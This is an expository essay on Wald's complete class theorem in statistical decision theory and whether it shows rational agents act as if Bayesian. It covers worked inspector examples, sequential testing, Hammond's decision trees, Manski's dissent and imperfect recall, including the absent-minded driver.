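# From Wald's complete class theorem to claims about rational agents

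## What Wald's theorem proves and what is claimed about agents

The complete class theorem is a result in statistical decision theory, which treats drawing conclusions from data as a choice among actions whose results can be better or worse. The statistician Abraham Wald (1902–1950) proved versions of it in the 1940s. The theorem is that, under certain conditions, every plan that is not wasteful is the best plan for a Bayesian with some choice of starting probabilities. A plan is wasteful if another available plan does at least as well whatever the facts are, and better in at least one case. A Bayesian assigns a probability to each possible set of facts in advance, revises those probabilities on the evidence, and takes the action with the best average result.

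Statisticians use Wald's theorem to decide which procedures deserve attention. Some writers on rationality and artificial intelligence go further and take it to show that any agent, human or machine, that does not waste value behaves as if it held probabilities and maximised expected value. How much of this follows from the theorem depends on conditions that are easy to miss in its general statement, though a small example makes them fairly obvious.

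### One machine and one test

An inspector must either ship a machine or hold it back, and the machine is either safe or faulty. A *state* is one complete way the unknown facts could be, fixed independently of what the agent does. Here there are two states, safe and faulty. The *actions* are shipping and holding. The *loss function* gives a number to each pair of state and action. Shipping a faulty machine has a loss of 10, holding a safe one has a loss of 2, and the two correct decisions have a loss of 0. Economists prefer *utility*, which is loss with the sign reversed. Before deciding, the inspector runs one test, which is right 80% of the time in either state. Its result, "safe" or "faulty", is the *observation*.

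A *policy*, or decision rule, assigns an action to every possible observation. With two test results and two actions, there are four policies. The *risk* of a policy in a given state is its expected loss over the test's random results. For example, suppose the inspector's policy is to follow the test. If the machine is safe, the test wrongly comes back "faulty" one time in five and the inspector holds the machine, for a risk of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the machine is faulty, the inspector wrongly ships it one time in five, for a risk of 0.2 × 10 = 2.

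| Policy | Risk if the machine is safe | Risk if the machine is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Always ship | 0 | 10 |
| Always hold | 2 | 0 |
| Follow the test | 0.4 | 2 |
| Do the opposite of the test | 1.6 | 8 |

One policy *dominates* another when its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Following the test dominates doing the opposite, which has four times the risk in both states. The other three policies are *undominated* (statisticians say "admissible"). Always shipping is the only policy with no risk when the machine is safe, and always holding is the only one with no risk when it is faulty. Following the test has lower risk than always shipping when the machine is faulty, and lower risk than always holding when it is safe.

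The inspector may also toss a coin to choose between policies, which makes a *randomised* policy. Tossing a fair coin between always shipping and always holding gives risks of 1 and 5. Following the test dominates this randomised policy too, although it dominates neither always shipping nor always holding.

The 80% is the test's accuracy, and the example has not yet used a probability that the machine is faulty. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states before any observation, and a *Bayes-optimal* policy is one with the lowest average risk under some prior. If the prior probability of a fault is p, the average risk is 10p for always shipping, 2(1 − p) for always holding, and 0.4(1 − p) + 2p for following the test. Following the test beats always shipping when p is above 1/21 (about 4.8%) and beats always holding when p is below 4/9 (about 44.4%).

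Updating on the test result leads to the same decisions. Shipping has the lower expected loss whenever the updated probability of a fault is below one in six. A "safe" result divides the odds of a fault by four, and a "faulty" result multiplies them by four. If the inspector starts with a 20% probability of a fault, it falls to about 6% after "safe", so the inspector ships, and rises to 50% after "faulty", so the inspector holds.

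So an inspector who thinks one machine in twenty is faulty and an inspector who thinks two in five are faulty act identically. An observer could not tell their priors apart, or distinguish either of them from a third inspector who has no opinion about fault rates and just does what the test indicates. All three are *as-if Bayesian*, meaning they behave as some Bayes-optimal policy would, however they reach their decisions.

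### The theorem when everything is finite

Suppose that there are finitely many states, observations and actions, that every loss is an ordinary finite number, that the agent knows the chance of each observation in each state, and that the agent may randomise. Then:

- A policy that is Bayes-optimal for a *full-support* prior, one that gives every state a probability above zero, is undominated.
- An undominated policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, and at least one such prior has full support.

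The first statement has a one-line proof. If another policy dominated this one, it would be better in some state and worse in none, and since that state has positive weight, the other policy's average loss would be lower too. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) states the two directions as separate results because the usual proof of the second guarantees only a prior that may give some states zero weight.

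That proof is geometric. Each policy is a point, with its risk in the safe state on the horizontal axis and its risk in the faulty state on the vertical. The four policies in the table are the corners of a parallelogram and the randomised policies fill it in, so the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The quadrant below and to the left of an undominated point contains no other available policy, because any policy there would dominate it. A straight line through the point can therefore separate the quadrant from the region of available policies. The line has the equation a × (risk if safe) + b × (risk if faulty) = c, and neither a nor b is negative because the quadrant lies entirely on the low side. Scaled to add up to one, a and b are a prior. Every available policy lies on or above the line, so none has a lower average risk under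 that prior than the undominated policy. For following the test, one such line is 0.8 × (risk if safe) + 0.2 × (risk if faulty) = 0.72, which gives the prior of the inspector who started at 20%. That policy sits at a corner, where many lines fit, so its priors range from 4.8% to 44.4%. A point partway along an edge has only one line and therefore only one prior.

With more than two states, a plane or hyperplane replaces the line. In *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) extend the argument to certain infinite sets of states, under added continuity and closedness conditions.

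A *complete class* is a set of policies such that every policy outside it is dominated by one inside it. In the finite case, the undominated policies form a complete class, so an agent who considers only those policies can always find one that is at least as good in every state as any given policy left out.

The coin matters more here than the machine example suggests, because the theorem would be false without it. Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a case with two possible worlds and three actions, worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in utility. Neither of the two risky actions dominates the cautious one, which is worth 2 in both worlds. But the cautious action is not optimal under any prior, since one of the risky actions always has an expected value of at least 5.5. With a coin, the agent can mix the two risky actions evenly, which gives an expected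 value of 5.5 in each world and dominates the cautious action.

### Priors that rule a state out

Both mentions of full support in the theorem need some care, because a prior that assigns zero probability to a state can make a dominated policy Bayes-optimal. Suppose the test never errs on a safe machine and still catches 80% of faulty ones. Following the test then has a risk of 0 if the machine is safe and 2 if it is faulty, while always shipping has risks of 0 and 10, so following the test dominates always shipping. Yet an inspector who is certain that the machine is safe expects no loss from either policy, so always shipping is Bayes-optimal for that inspector.

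In the other direction, the problem arises when there are infinitely many actions. A commenter on Demski's essay, jessicata, raised it with the example of a forecaster who must state the probability that a coin lands heads and is scored by squared error. The loss from forecasting q is (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. Always forecasting 0% gives no loss on tails, and every other forecast gives some, so no policy dominates it. But a forecaster whose prior for heads is h minimizes expected loss by forecasting exactly h, so 0% is optimal only if h = 0, a prior that rules out heads.

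Demski accepted the point. Separation gives "no policy has a lower average risk", and he had been assuming a strict inequality. He suspected that full support might still hold with finitely many actions, but did not have a proof. He reworded the theorem so that a policy is undominated if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for "some prior". Under the new wording, the inspector who is certain the machine is safe and always ships is wrongly classed as undominated.

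His suspicion about finite actions was right. A forecaster who moves from 0% to a small q gains 2q − q² if the coin lands heads and loses q² if it lands tails. For very small q the gain is far larger than the loss, so if heads has any positive prior probability, some forecast above 0% is better than 0%. If only whole percentages are allowed, the smallest move is to 1%, which gains 0.0199 or loses 0.0001, and it improves the expected score only if the prior for heads is above 0.5%. With a smaller positive prior, 0% is optimal even though the prior has full support. This happens because finitely many actions leave gaps between them, and a small enough prior on the neglected state doesn't justify moving across a gap.

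For the general case, the mathematics comes from economics, where people take the place of states and the question is which outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. *Admissible points of convex sets* (Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell, 1953) proved that every such outcome is a limit of outcomes that are best for some strictly positive weights. For example, the 0% forecast is the limit of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, each of which is optimal for a full-support prior. The finite theorem requires more than a limit. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that strictly positive weights suffice, without taking limits, when the options form a convex polyhedron, a shape with finitely many flat faces, and the utilities are piecewise linear and concave. Finite problems meet these conditions because their randomised policies form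 such a shape and risk is linear in the probabilities used to randomise.

Che and colleagues also give an exact rule that covers the cases positive weights miss. An option is Pareto optimal exactly when it is among the winners at every step of some finite sequence of optimisations, where each step compares only the winners of the previous one and the last step uses strictly positive weights. For the inspector who is certain the machine is safe, the first step puts all the weight on "safe" and leaves always shipping and following the test tied at zero. The second step gives "faulty" some weight, which eliminates always shipping.

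A Bayesian who gives heads a prior probability of zero keeps it at zero after any evidence that had some chance of occurring without heads. Prior probabilities of zero therefore matter for a claim about agents, because a person can act like some Bayesian and still be unable to learn about heads from such evidence.

### What Wald was solving

Wald developed his theory for statistical problems, not as a theory of rational agents. In 1939 he set out a single framework for problems that statisticians had handled separately, such as estimating a quantity and testing a hypothesis. He described each as a choice among decisions with a risk in every state, and studied the policy whose largest risk is as small as possible, now known as *minimax*. Sorting policies by dominance narrows the choice before any such criterion is applied. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*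 (1947), Wald showed under weak conditions that for any procedure outside a certain class there is one inside it whose risk is no higher in any state, and applied the result to hypothesis testing. His long paper of 1949 and the 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions* built this into a general theory. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) treats the case with finitely many distributions and decisions.

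In this programme, a prior can be a device for finding good procedures without anyone believing it. Suppose the inspector refuses to guess at fault rates and wants the smallest worst-case risk. Any single policy in the table has a worst-case risk of at least 2. Her best plan is to hold after a "faulty" result and to ship with probability 5/9 after a "safe" one, which brings her risk to about 1.11 in both states. That plan is undominated, so the theorem supplies a prior for it. The only such prior gives a 4/9 chance of a fault, which she never believed.

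Others drew the Bayesian conclusion early. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) presents personalistic statistics, which treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, as a natural late development of the non-Bayesian tradition. He sees the analysis of admissibility as leading towards it, but adds that his stronger expressions are "not meant with mathematical finality".

### The claim about agents

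Recent writers often draw the lesson without Savage's caution. Bajgiran and Owhadi write that, by the complete class theorem, Pareto optimal models "must be Bayesian", and they base their method for combining expert opinions on that claim, although they allow that people may not model this way in practice. Demski makes the fullest case for the theorem as a foundation for decision theory, and his reasons concern what the rival arguments lack.

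The best known of these rival arguments is the Dutch book. Somebody whose betting prices break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that together lose money in every outcome. Money pumps are the equivalent for preferences. A person who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry will pay for a series of trades that ends with the flavor they started with. Demski thinks both arguments are useful in practice, but he objects that the penalty occurs in an imagined game with money, and that an agent who only cares about the results of its actual decisions has no reason to care how it would do in that game. He adds that believing something is not the same as being willing to bet on it.

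The complete class argument criticizes a dominated policy by pointing to a better one, so it doesn't require a bookmaker who exploits the agent. Polson and Zantedeschi give an example in which the better policy is worth adopting. A forecaster predicts the next toss of a biased coin by the share of heads so far, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. After ten tails in a row the forecast for heads is 0%, and if heads then comes up the loss is infinite. This can happen with any coin that sometimes lands heads and sometimes tails, so the expected loss is infinite in every state. Adding half a head and half a tail to the count before dividing makes it finite in every state. The amended rule gives the same forecasts as a Bayesian with a particular prior, but a forecaster has reason to adopt it without caring about Bayesianism.

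Demski recognizes that an argument for using probabilities should not start from them, and the theorem as stated has several built in. For the numerical losses, he first appeals to the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which derives utilities from consistent preferences among gambles. He then outlines a way to weaken its axioms by treating coin flips as part of the world, which he presents as a sketch with details to follow. He handles the reliability of the test by counting the error as part of the state, so there is one world in which the machine is safe and the test comes back "safe", another in which it is safe and the test comes back "faulty", and so on.

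The inspector's problem now has four states and no longer includes the agreed figure of 80%. Doing the opposite of what the test indicates incurs no loss in the two states where the test is wrong, and no other policy does as well in both, so it is now undominated. It is Bayes-optimal for somebody who thinks that one machine in five is faulty and that the test errs 80% of the time. Every other policy is also undominated, because shipping more often after a given result helps if the machine is safe and hurts if it is faulty. Dominance therefore excludes no policy, and "acts as if Bayesian" is true of all possible behaviour. The theorem restricted the inspector's choices in the two-state version because she had already supplied a probability.

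In the comments on the essay, jessicata objects that an undominated outcome can be rationalised as the maximum of some weighted sum even if it wasn't produced by maximising one. Her example is Nash bargaining, a procedure for splitting gains between two parties. Its results are Pareto optimal, and one can find weights that fit them afterwards, but the procedure doesn't use those weights. She says the same is true of Bayesianism, and Demski replies that he basically agrees.

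An agent can also avoid dominance without acting on the prior it actually has. Suppose an inspector believes that 1% of machines are faulty but always holds them anyway. Given her belief, she expects to lose 1.98 per machine, whereas she would expect to lose only 0.1 if she always shipped. She is still undominated. By the theorem, her rule is optimal for some Bayesian, but that Bayesian thinks faults are at least 44.4% likely. Her conduct seems irrational, but if it is, the reason must be something other than dominance.

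### Manski's dissent

The economist Charles Manski starts from nearly the same demand as Demski but reaches a different conclusion. *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge* (Manski 2008), the working-paper version of *Actualist rationality* (2011), considers a farmer who must choose between planting corn, planting soy and leaving a field fallow without knowing costs, yields or prices. The farmer wants to profit from this field this year. The standard case for expected utility requires consistency among the choices he would make from every other menu of crops. Manski sees no reason for the farmer to care about those hypothetical choices. He argues that a prescription should promote welfare in the problem the agent actually faces, a principle he calls respect for actuality.

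When the agent knows only the actions, the states and the payoffs, Manski finds only one prescription compelling enough for everybody, which is not to choose a dominated action. If the agent also knows the probabilities of the states, Manski adds a related condition, respect for stochastic dominance, which compares the whole distribution of payoffs that each action offers. Maximising expected utility is then one acceptable way to choose among the remaining actions, but it has no special status. Minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall from the best achievable result, is another.

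Demski regards his own position as close to this one, but he disagrees with Manski about the complete class theorem. By Demski's account, Manski dismisses the theorem as one more bad argument, while Demski thinks it answers Manski's concerns "almost precisely". Demski has a point, because the theorem refers only to the states, actions and losses at hand, and its premise is the one rule that Manski accepts. But the two then agree about which policies are acceptable, and can dispute only whether calling those policies Bayesian adds anything.

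It would add something if the prior stayed the same from one problem to the next, but the inspector who minimises her worst-case loss shows that it can change. Her method coincides with minimax regret here, because the best achievable loss is zero in both states. Her implied probability of a fault was 44.4%. If the loss from shipping a faulty machine rises from 10 to 20, the same method yields a policy that is Bayes-optimal only for a probability of 28.6%. Her implied "belief" changes because the stakes do, even though the machines are the same. Polson and Zantedeschi note that the same can happen with forecasts made from growing amounts of data, where each forecast can be undominated on its own while the sequence fits no single prior.

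Manski usually answers a charge of inconsistency by asking who is worse off. If the inspector faces only one of these two contracts, nobody is. But suppose she faces both at once, with machines from the same batch that are all safe or all faulty, and adds up the losses. By always holding under the expensive contract and relying more on the test under the cheap one, she can cut her total risk in the faulty state by about 0.7 without changing it in the safe state. Her original policies are therefore dominated as a pair, though neither is dominated alone. If she chooses both policies together and avoids dominance, a single prior fits the whole plan.

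So the theorem can deliver one set of beliefs for a whole course of action, but only if the agent treats that course of action as one problem. This is an extra assumption, and it joins the others that the claim about agents needs, besides finite lists of states, observations and actions:

1. A fixed loss. Each pair of state and action has a number, and the numbers stay put while the agent compares policies. An inspector who cannot say how a delay compares with an accident has no risks to plot.

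2. Given states. The list of ways the facts could be is complete before the agent chooses, and the choice does not affect which of them is true. Holding a machine does not make it safe.

3. Dominance over all of the states. One policy beats another only if it does no worse in every state on the list, including those that the agent thinks absurd. The longer the list, the fewer policies dominance removes, and in the inspector's four-state version it removes none.

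4. A whole policy, chosen once. The agent settles what to do after every possible observation before seeing any of them, and then carries the plan out. Separate good choices need not add up to a good plan, as the two contracts show.

5. Coins with known chances. The agent can randomise among policies, agrees on the odds, and judges a mixture by its expected loss. Without this the region of available policies may not be convex, and the separating line may not exist.

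## An inspector who can test again: from one decision to a sequence

The complete class theorem covers agents that act, see what happens and act again, although people often describe it as a result about single decisions. That description seems to fit the assumption that the agent chooses a whole policy once, but nothing limits how much a policy may contain. It can cover which tests to run, when to stop testing and what to do at the end. The theorem applies to such a policy in the same way as to a plain choice between shipping and holding.

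### A plan with several stages

In 1949 Wald noted that one of his earlier papers had already treated experiments that proceed in stages, as well as the classical kind in which the statistician fixes all the observations in advance. In the preface to his 1950 book, he writes that until about ten years earlier, statistical theory had, with few exceptions, assumed a single stage of experimentation. His general theory drops that restriction.

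To do this he broadened the idea of a policy. Wald's *decision function* has an entry for every record the experimenter might have at any stage, including the empty one at the start. Each entry is either a final decision or a set of further observations to make. The experimenter looks up the entry for the current record, carries it out, adds any results to the record and repeats this until an entry gives a final decision. The function therefore specifies in advance what the experimenter will do, whatever the data turn out to be. Its risk in a given state is the expected loss from the final decision plus the expected cost of the observations. Because each function has one risk for each state, dominance and Bayes-optimality mean what they meant for a single decision.

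In one of Wald's examples, an experimenter takes nine noisy measurements and must decide whether the true average is below zero. Deciding by the mean of the nine dominates deciding by their median. The experimenter can do better still by taking four measurements first, and the other five only if the mean of the four is close to zero. When the true average is far from zero, this usually saves the last five measurements. The error rate barely changes if the experimenter stops at four only when their mean is far enough from zero.

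Wald proved his complete class results for these longer policies, with single-stage experiments as a special case. Under one set of assumptions, the Bayes-optimal decision functions form a complete class among all those whose risk is bounded. Under slightly weaker assumptions, the same holds if the class also includes functions that come arbitrarily close to Bayes-optimal along some sequence of priors. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) also studies sequential policies, for an agent who chooses among several actions and can, at each stage, either stop and act or pay for more information.

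### Two tests at 0.1 each

Suppose the inspector can now run up to two tests, each of which adds 0.1 to her loss. The other losses and the 80% accuracy are as before, and the two tests' errors are independent. Call a "safe" result good and a "faulty" result bad.

The inspector can ship at once, hold at once, or test. After the first result she can ship, hold or test again. If she tests again, there are four ways to choose between shipping and holding based on the second result. She therefore has six continuations after each first result, which gives 36 plans that begin with a test. Not counting randomised plans, there are 38 in all, and all but five are dominated.

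| Plan | Risk if the machine is safe | Risk if the machine is faulty | Optimal when the prior probability of a fault is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship untested | 0 | 10 | below 3.1% |
| Retest after a bad result, hold only if both are bad | 0.20 | 3.78 | 3.1% to 15.2% |
| Test once and follow the result | 0.50 | 2.10 | 15.2% to 20.2% |
| Retest after a good result, ship only if both are good | 0.90 | 0.52 | 20.2% to 67.9% |
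| Hold untested | 2 | 0 | above 67.9% |

The second row shows how the costs enter. If the machine is safe, both tests come back bad one time in 25, for an expected loss of 0.04 × 2 = 0.08. She always pays for one test and pays for a second one time in five, which adds 0.12 on average. If the machine is faulty, she ships it unless both tests come back bad, so she ships it with probability 0.36. The expected loss from shipping is 3.6, and the tests add 0.18 on average.

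The ranges in the last column come from comparing neighbouring rows. If p is the prior probability of a fault, testing once beats retesting after a bad result when 1.68p is greater than 0.3(1 − p), so p must be above 15.2%. It beats retesting after a good result when 1.58p is less than 0.4(1 − p), so p must be below 20.2%. When the inspector had only a single free test, following its result was optimal for any prior between 4.8% and 44.4%. Because she now has more plans to choose from, an observer who sees her test once and stop can place her as-if prior within a narrower band, about five percentage points wide.

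Some of the 33 dominated plans are silly, but others have flaws that no single decision would show. An inspector who buys a second test and ignores the result has risks of 0.60 and 2.20, which are 0.1 worse in each state than if she had stopped after the first test. Another inspector, who always buys both tests and ships unless both results are bad, has risks of 0.28 and 3.80. The plan in the second row of the table dominates hers because, after a good first result, she pays for a test that cannot change what she does.

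So far the inspector has compared whole plans. She could instead start with a prior of 18% and decide at each point what to do next. Shipping immediately has an expected loss of 1.80 and holding immediately 1.64, while testing once and following the result has 0.79, so she tests. A good result lowers the probability of a fault to 5.2%. Shipping then has an expected loss of 0.52, against 0.58 for a second test, so she ships. A bad result raises the probability to 46.8%. Holding then has an expected loss of 1.06, against 1.25 for a second test, so she holds. Updating by Bayes' theorem leads her to the plan in the third row, which is also the plan in the table with the lowest expected loss at a prior of 18%.

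Wald gives the general recipe. With a given number of tests left, the lowest expected loss is either the loss from the best immediate decision or the cost of a test plus the average, over its results, of the lowest expected loss from the updated prior with one test fewer, whichever is smaller. The inspector can therefore work backwards. With one test left, she should ship if the probability of a fault is below 6.0%, hold if it is above 41.7%, and test in between. A good first result takes her below 6.0% only if she started below 20.2%, and a bad one takes her above 41.7% only if she started above 15.2%, so the two methods give the same band.

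The probabilities at which she should stop and ship form an unbroken interval, as do those at which she should stop and hold, so both sets are convex. Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, recall that their earlier proof that a standard sequential test is optimal relied on the convexity of certain sets of priors. The limit of two tests does not matter in principle. Wald shows that the best plan with at most m tests comes within W²/(cm) of the best plan with no limit, where W is the largest possible loss and c the cost of a test. For the machine this is 1,000/m, which is a very loose guarantee when m is 2.

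### Keeping to a plan or working it out again

A sequence does add time between choosing a plan and finishing it. The theorem ranks plans but does not imply that an agent will carry one out. When the first result arrives, the inspector can follow her plan or set it aside and work out afresh what to do. If she is a Bayesian who keeps the same prior and updates it, both approaches lead to the same choices, apart from ties, but for other agents the choices can be very different.

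The inspector who refuses to guess at fault rates wants the smallest worst-case risk. With two tests available, her best plan is to hold after a bad first result. After a good one, she retests with probability 81% and otherwise ships. If she retests, she follows the second result. Her risk is 0.82 in both states. The plan is undominated because it mixes two neighbouring rows in the table, and it is optimal only for a prior of 20.2%.

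She now runs the first test and applies the same worst-case method to the remaining decisions. She has no probability to revise, so her calculation is the same whether the result is good or bad. The smallest worst-case risk now comes from holding with probability 4/9 and otherwise buying the second test and following it, which gives a risk of 1.17 in both states. Including the price of the first test, her total risk is 1.27 in both states. Her conduct is dominated by retesting after a good result and shipping only if both results are good, which has risks of 0.90 and 0.52, even though she began with an undominated plan and used the same method throughout.

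She can avoid this by remembering the plan and sticking to it. She can also treat 20.2% as if it were her opinion and update it. This allows everything in her plan but doesn't dictate the 81%, because at exactly 20.2%, shipping and retesting after a good result are equally good. Either way, an agent that acts in steps needs a way to make its later choices fit its earlier ones, which the theorem does not supply.

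### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond based an argument for expected utility on the requirement that later choices should be consistent with earlier ones. His 1988 paper uses decision trees. At some branching points the agent chooses the branch, at others chance determines it with known odds, and at others an unknown fact is revealed. Each path ends in a consequence. The forum post *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) sets out the argument's premises in an AI-written summary that Hammond endorsed.

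Hammond places three conditions on the agent's rule for acting in trees. If two trees make the same consequences achievable, the rule must lead to the same consequences in both, however differently the trees branch. At every choice point, it must give the same choice it would give if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. And it must cover every finite tree that can be built from the given consequences. An agent whose rule meets these conditions ranks its prospects completely and without cycles. If small changes in the odds never make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable, the agent also maximises expected utility. With some further conditions on the states, it has subjective probabilities too.

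To see how the premises do this, imagine somebody who prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Put her in a tree where she has a 75% chance of getting nothing and a 25% chance of choosing between the certain $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000. Seen from the start, her two plans amount to a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. By the first premise she must end up with the 20% chance of $4,000, since she would choose it from a tree offering the two directly. But if she reaches the choice, only the certain $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000 lie ahead, and by the second premise she takes the $3,000, so she cannot satisfy both premises. She can avoid this conflict in every tree only if her preference between two prospects survives mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any third. This is the independence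 axiom, which many people violate in the way the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Hammond thus derives the averaging over chance events that Wald's theorem takes for granted.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, returns to the argument and separates planned from actual behaviour. An agent can revise its plan at each new point in the tree, so a plan made at the start settles only the first move. Actual behaviour consists of the first move of whatever plan the agent holds at each point it reaches. Hammond calls a family of pairwise preferences *prerational* if some rule for behaviour leads, from every point in every finite tree, to exactly the consequences that those preferences favour among those still achievable. He proves that this happens if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a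 strict form of the sure-thing principle. Under that principle, how the agent ranks two prospects given an event does not depend on what it would get if the event did not occur.

Because the principle is strict, it excludes events with probability zero, and Hammond also gives every chance branch in his trees a positive probability. He notes that without this requirement, the theory would trivially imply that nothing is ever regrettable. If the agent had no chance of reaching a choice between two options, planning to take either one would give the same gamble. An axiom that made the options equally good whenever the plans were would then make every pair of options equally good. A full-support prior prevents the same problem in the complete class theorem.

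Everything then depends on the idea that only the consequences still reachable matter. The inspector who uses the worst-case method rejects this idea if she keeps to her plan. Suppose a company rule obliged her to ship any machine that failed the first test. By her method she would then hold every machine that passed, because shipping the ones that failed makes the loss from faulty machines so large that reducing it outweighs everything else. Without the rule, she would ship a machine that passed or test it again. So what she does after a good result depends on what would have happened after a bad one, even though she already knows the bad result did not occur.

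This dependence violates Hammond's premises but not dominance, since the inspector's original plan is undominated. She can say that she chose the plan as a whole, with each part balancing the others. An agent that can keep to a plan can give this answer. One that cannot will end up re-deriving its choices, and the jump in risk from 0.82 to 1.27 is a practical reason for it to use a method whose choices stay the same when they are re-derived at a later step. The demand that the rule cover every finite tree is harder to defend on practical grounds. Manski's farmer saw no reason to care about menus he would never face, and presumably he wouldn't care about trees he would never face either.

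Completeness shows less than it may seem to in Hammond's framework, because it follows from little more than the requirement that the rule name at least one acceptable option at every choice point. The rule may name several. In the discussion of the post, Grilo accepts a commenter's reading that the result shows how one can represent an agent's behaviour but leaves open how the agent should deliberate. If an agent finds two options incomparable and picks one arbitrarily, the theorem treats them as equally good.

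### Two steps without memory

An agent can keep to a plan only if it knows where it is in the plan, and it can re-derive its choices by updating only if it knows what it has learned. Wald's decision functions meet both requirements because each entry corresponds to a complete record of the observations so far and the stages at which the experimenter made them. An agent that remembers all its earlier observations and actions has *perfect recall*.

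An inspector who forgets her earlier tests can turn a sensible plan into a foolish one. Suppose she plans to retest a machine after a bad result and hold it only if both results are bad, but she never remembers whether she has tested it before, and nothing limits the number of tests. She treats each bad result as the first, so she tests every machine until it passes and then ships it. Her risks in the two states are about 0.13 and 10.5, and both would be lower if she shipped every machine untested.

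That does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a prior only for undominated policies. A problem does arise for an agent that acts twice, going left or right each time. In state L it gets a reward of 1 if it goes left both times, in state R it gets 1 if it goes right both times, and otherwise it gets 0. The agent cannot tell the first step from the second and has no record to consult, so its policy is a single number, the probability p of going left at each step. Its expected reward is p² in L and (1 − p)² in R.

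With p = 1/2, the agent's average payoff is 1/4 in each state. Raising p improves the payoff in L and reduces it in R, and lowering p does the opposite, so no available policy dominates this one. If L has prior probability w, the expected payoff is wp² + (1 − w)(1 − p)². This is a U-shaped function of p, so it is highest at one of the ends, where the agent always goes left or always goes right. The expected payoff there is the larger of w and 1 − w, which is at least 1/2. The policy with p = 1/2 has an expected payoff of 1/4 whatever w is, so it is not optimal for any prior, even though it is undominated. The same is true of every p strictly between 0 and 1. The two policies at the ends are also undominated, and they are the only Bayes-optimal ones.

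The geometric proof fails at the step that requires a convex region. The achievable payoffs lie on a curve from (1, 0) to (0, 1) that bends towards (0, 0), so no policy achieves the payoffs on the straight line between those endpoints, such as the midpoint (1/2, 1/2). Every line through (1/4, 1/4) that could represent a prior has available policies on its better side.

Letting the agent use one remembered coin flip fixes this problem. Before the first step, somebody flips a coin and writes the result on a card. The agent reads the card at both steps and goes left on heads and right on tails. It then earns an average of 1/2 in each state, which dominates earning 1/4 in each. Coins with other odds give every other point on the straight line. All of these policies are optimal for an agent that thinks L and R are equally likely, so every undominated policy is again optimal for some prior.

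The card does not show which step the agent is on, but knowing the step would not help. If the agent knew the step but remembered nothing, it could go left with probability p on the first step and q on the second, which gives a payoff of pq in L and (1 − p)(1 − q) in R. For any given payoff in L, the payoff in R is highest when p and q are equal, so the best payoffs lie on the same curve as before. The agent lacks a way to match its second action to its first. If it could remember its first action, it could choose that action by a coin flip and then repeat it.

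In game theory, a *mixed strategy* picks a complete plan by chance before anything happens, while a *behavioural strategy* randomises afresh each time the agent acts. An agent with perfect recall can get any payoffs from a behavioural strategy that it could get from a mixed one. Wald defines randomised policies stage by stage, which is safe because the full record is available at each stage. The assumption about coins requires randomising among whole policies, which the agent with two steps can't do, even though it can randomise freely at each step.

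This matters even when nobody literally loses their memory. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, cite the mathematician John Isbell's interpretation, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members share interests and act at different times on instructions from the centre. Two clerks who receive identical instruction sheets and cannot contact each other are in the position of the agent that goes left or right. So are two calls to a language model that keeps no record between them. If head office flips the coin and prints the result on both sheets, the clerks can match their actions.

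### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's own example is a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The first exit on the highway takes him to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second takes him home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

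If he decides on a fixed action, he gets 0 by exiting and 1 by continuing. He never gets home, because that takes a different action at each exit. If he flips a fair coin at every exit, his expected payoff is 1.25, and his best strategy, continuing with probability 2/3, gives 4/3. Flipping a coin once in the bar would not help, because it could only choose between a plan worth 0 and a plan worth 1. The driver needs a fresh flip at each exit so that he has a chance of acting differently at the two, whereas the agent with two steps needed one shared flip to act the same way twice.

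Piccione and Rubinstein call the driver's condition *absentmindedness*, meaning that he can pass through two points on the same path without being able to tell them apart. They also prove Isbell's result that, without absentmindedness and for given probabilities of chance events, some plan with no randomising does at least as well as any behavioural strategy. If there is absentmindedness, there are always payoffs for which randomising does strictly better.

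Engineers meet the same difficulty in *partially observed* decision problems, where the situation changes from step to step and each observation reveals only part of it. An agent with memory can condense its record into a probability for each hidden situation and act on that, as the inspector does when she bases her next decision on 5.2% or 46.8%. A *memoryless* policy responds only to the latest observation. Such policies are simple and take little computation to run, but they can need randomness even when the prior is known, as the driver does, and they can be undominated without being optimal for any prior, as the agent with two steps shows. A designer therefore cannot find all the undominated memoryless policies by trying every prior and keeping the best memoryless policy for each.

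The driver's case again raises the question of whether to re-derive a plan, and the answer is stranger for him than for the inspector. Suppose he won't toss a coin to decide, and in the bar he plans to continue. At an exit, he reasons that he is equally likely to be at the first or the second. Exiting is then worth 2 on average and continuing is worth 1, so he wants to change his plan. But he has learned nothing, since he already knew he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed.

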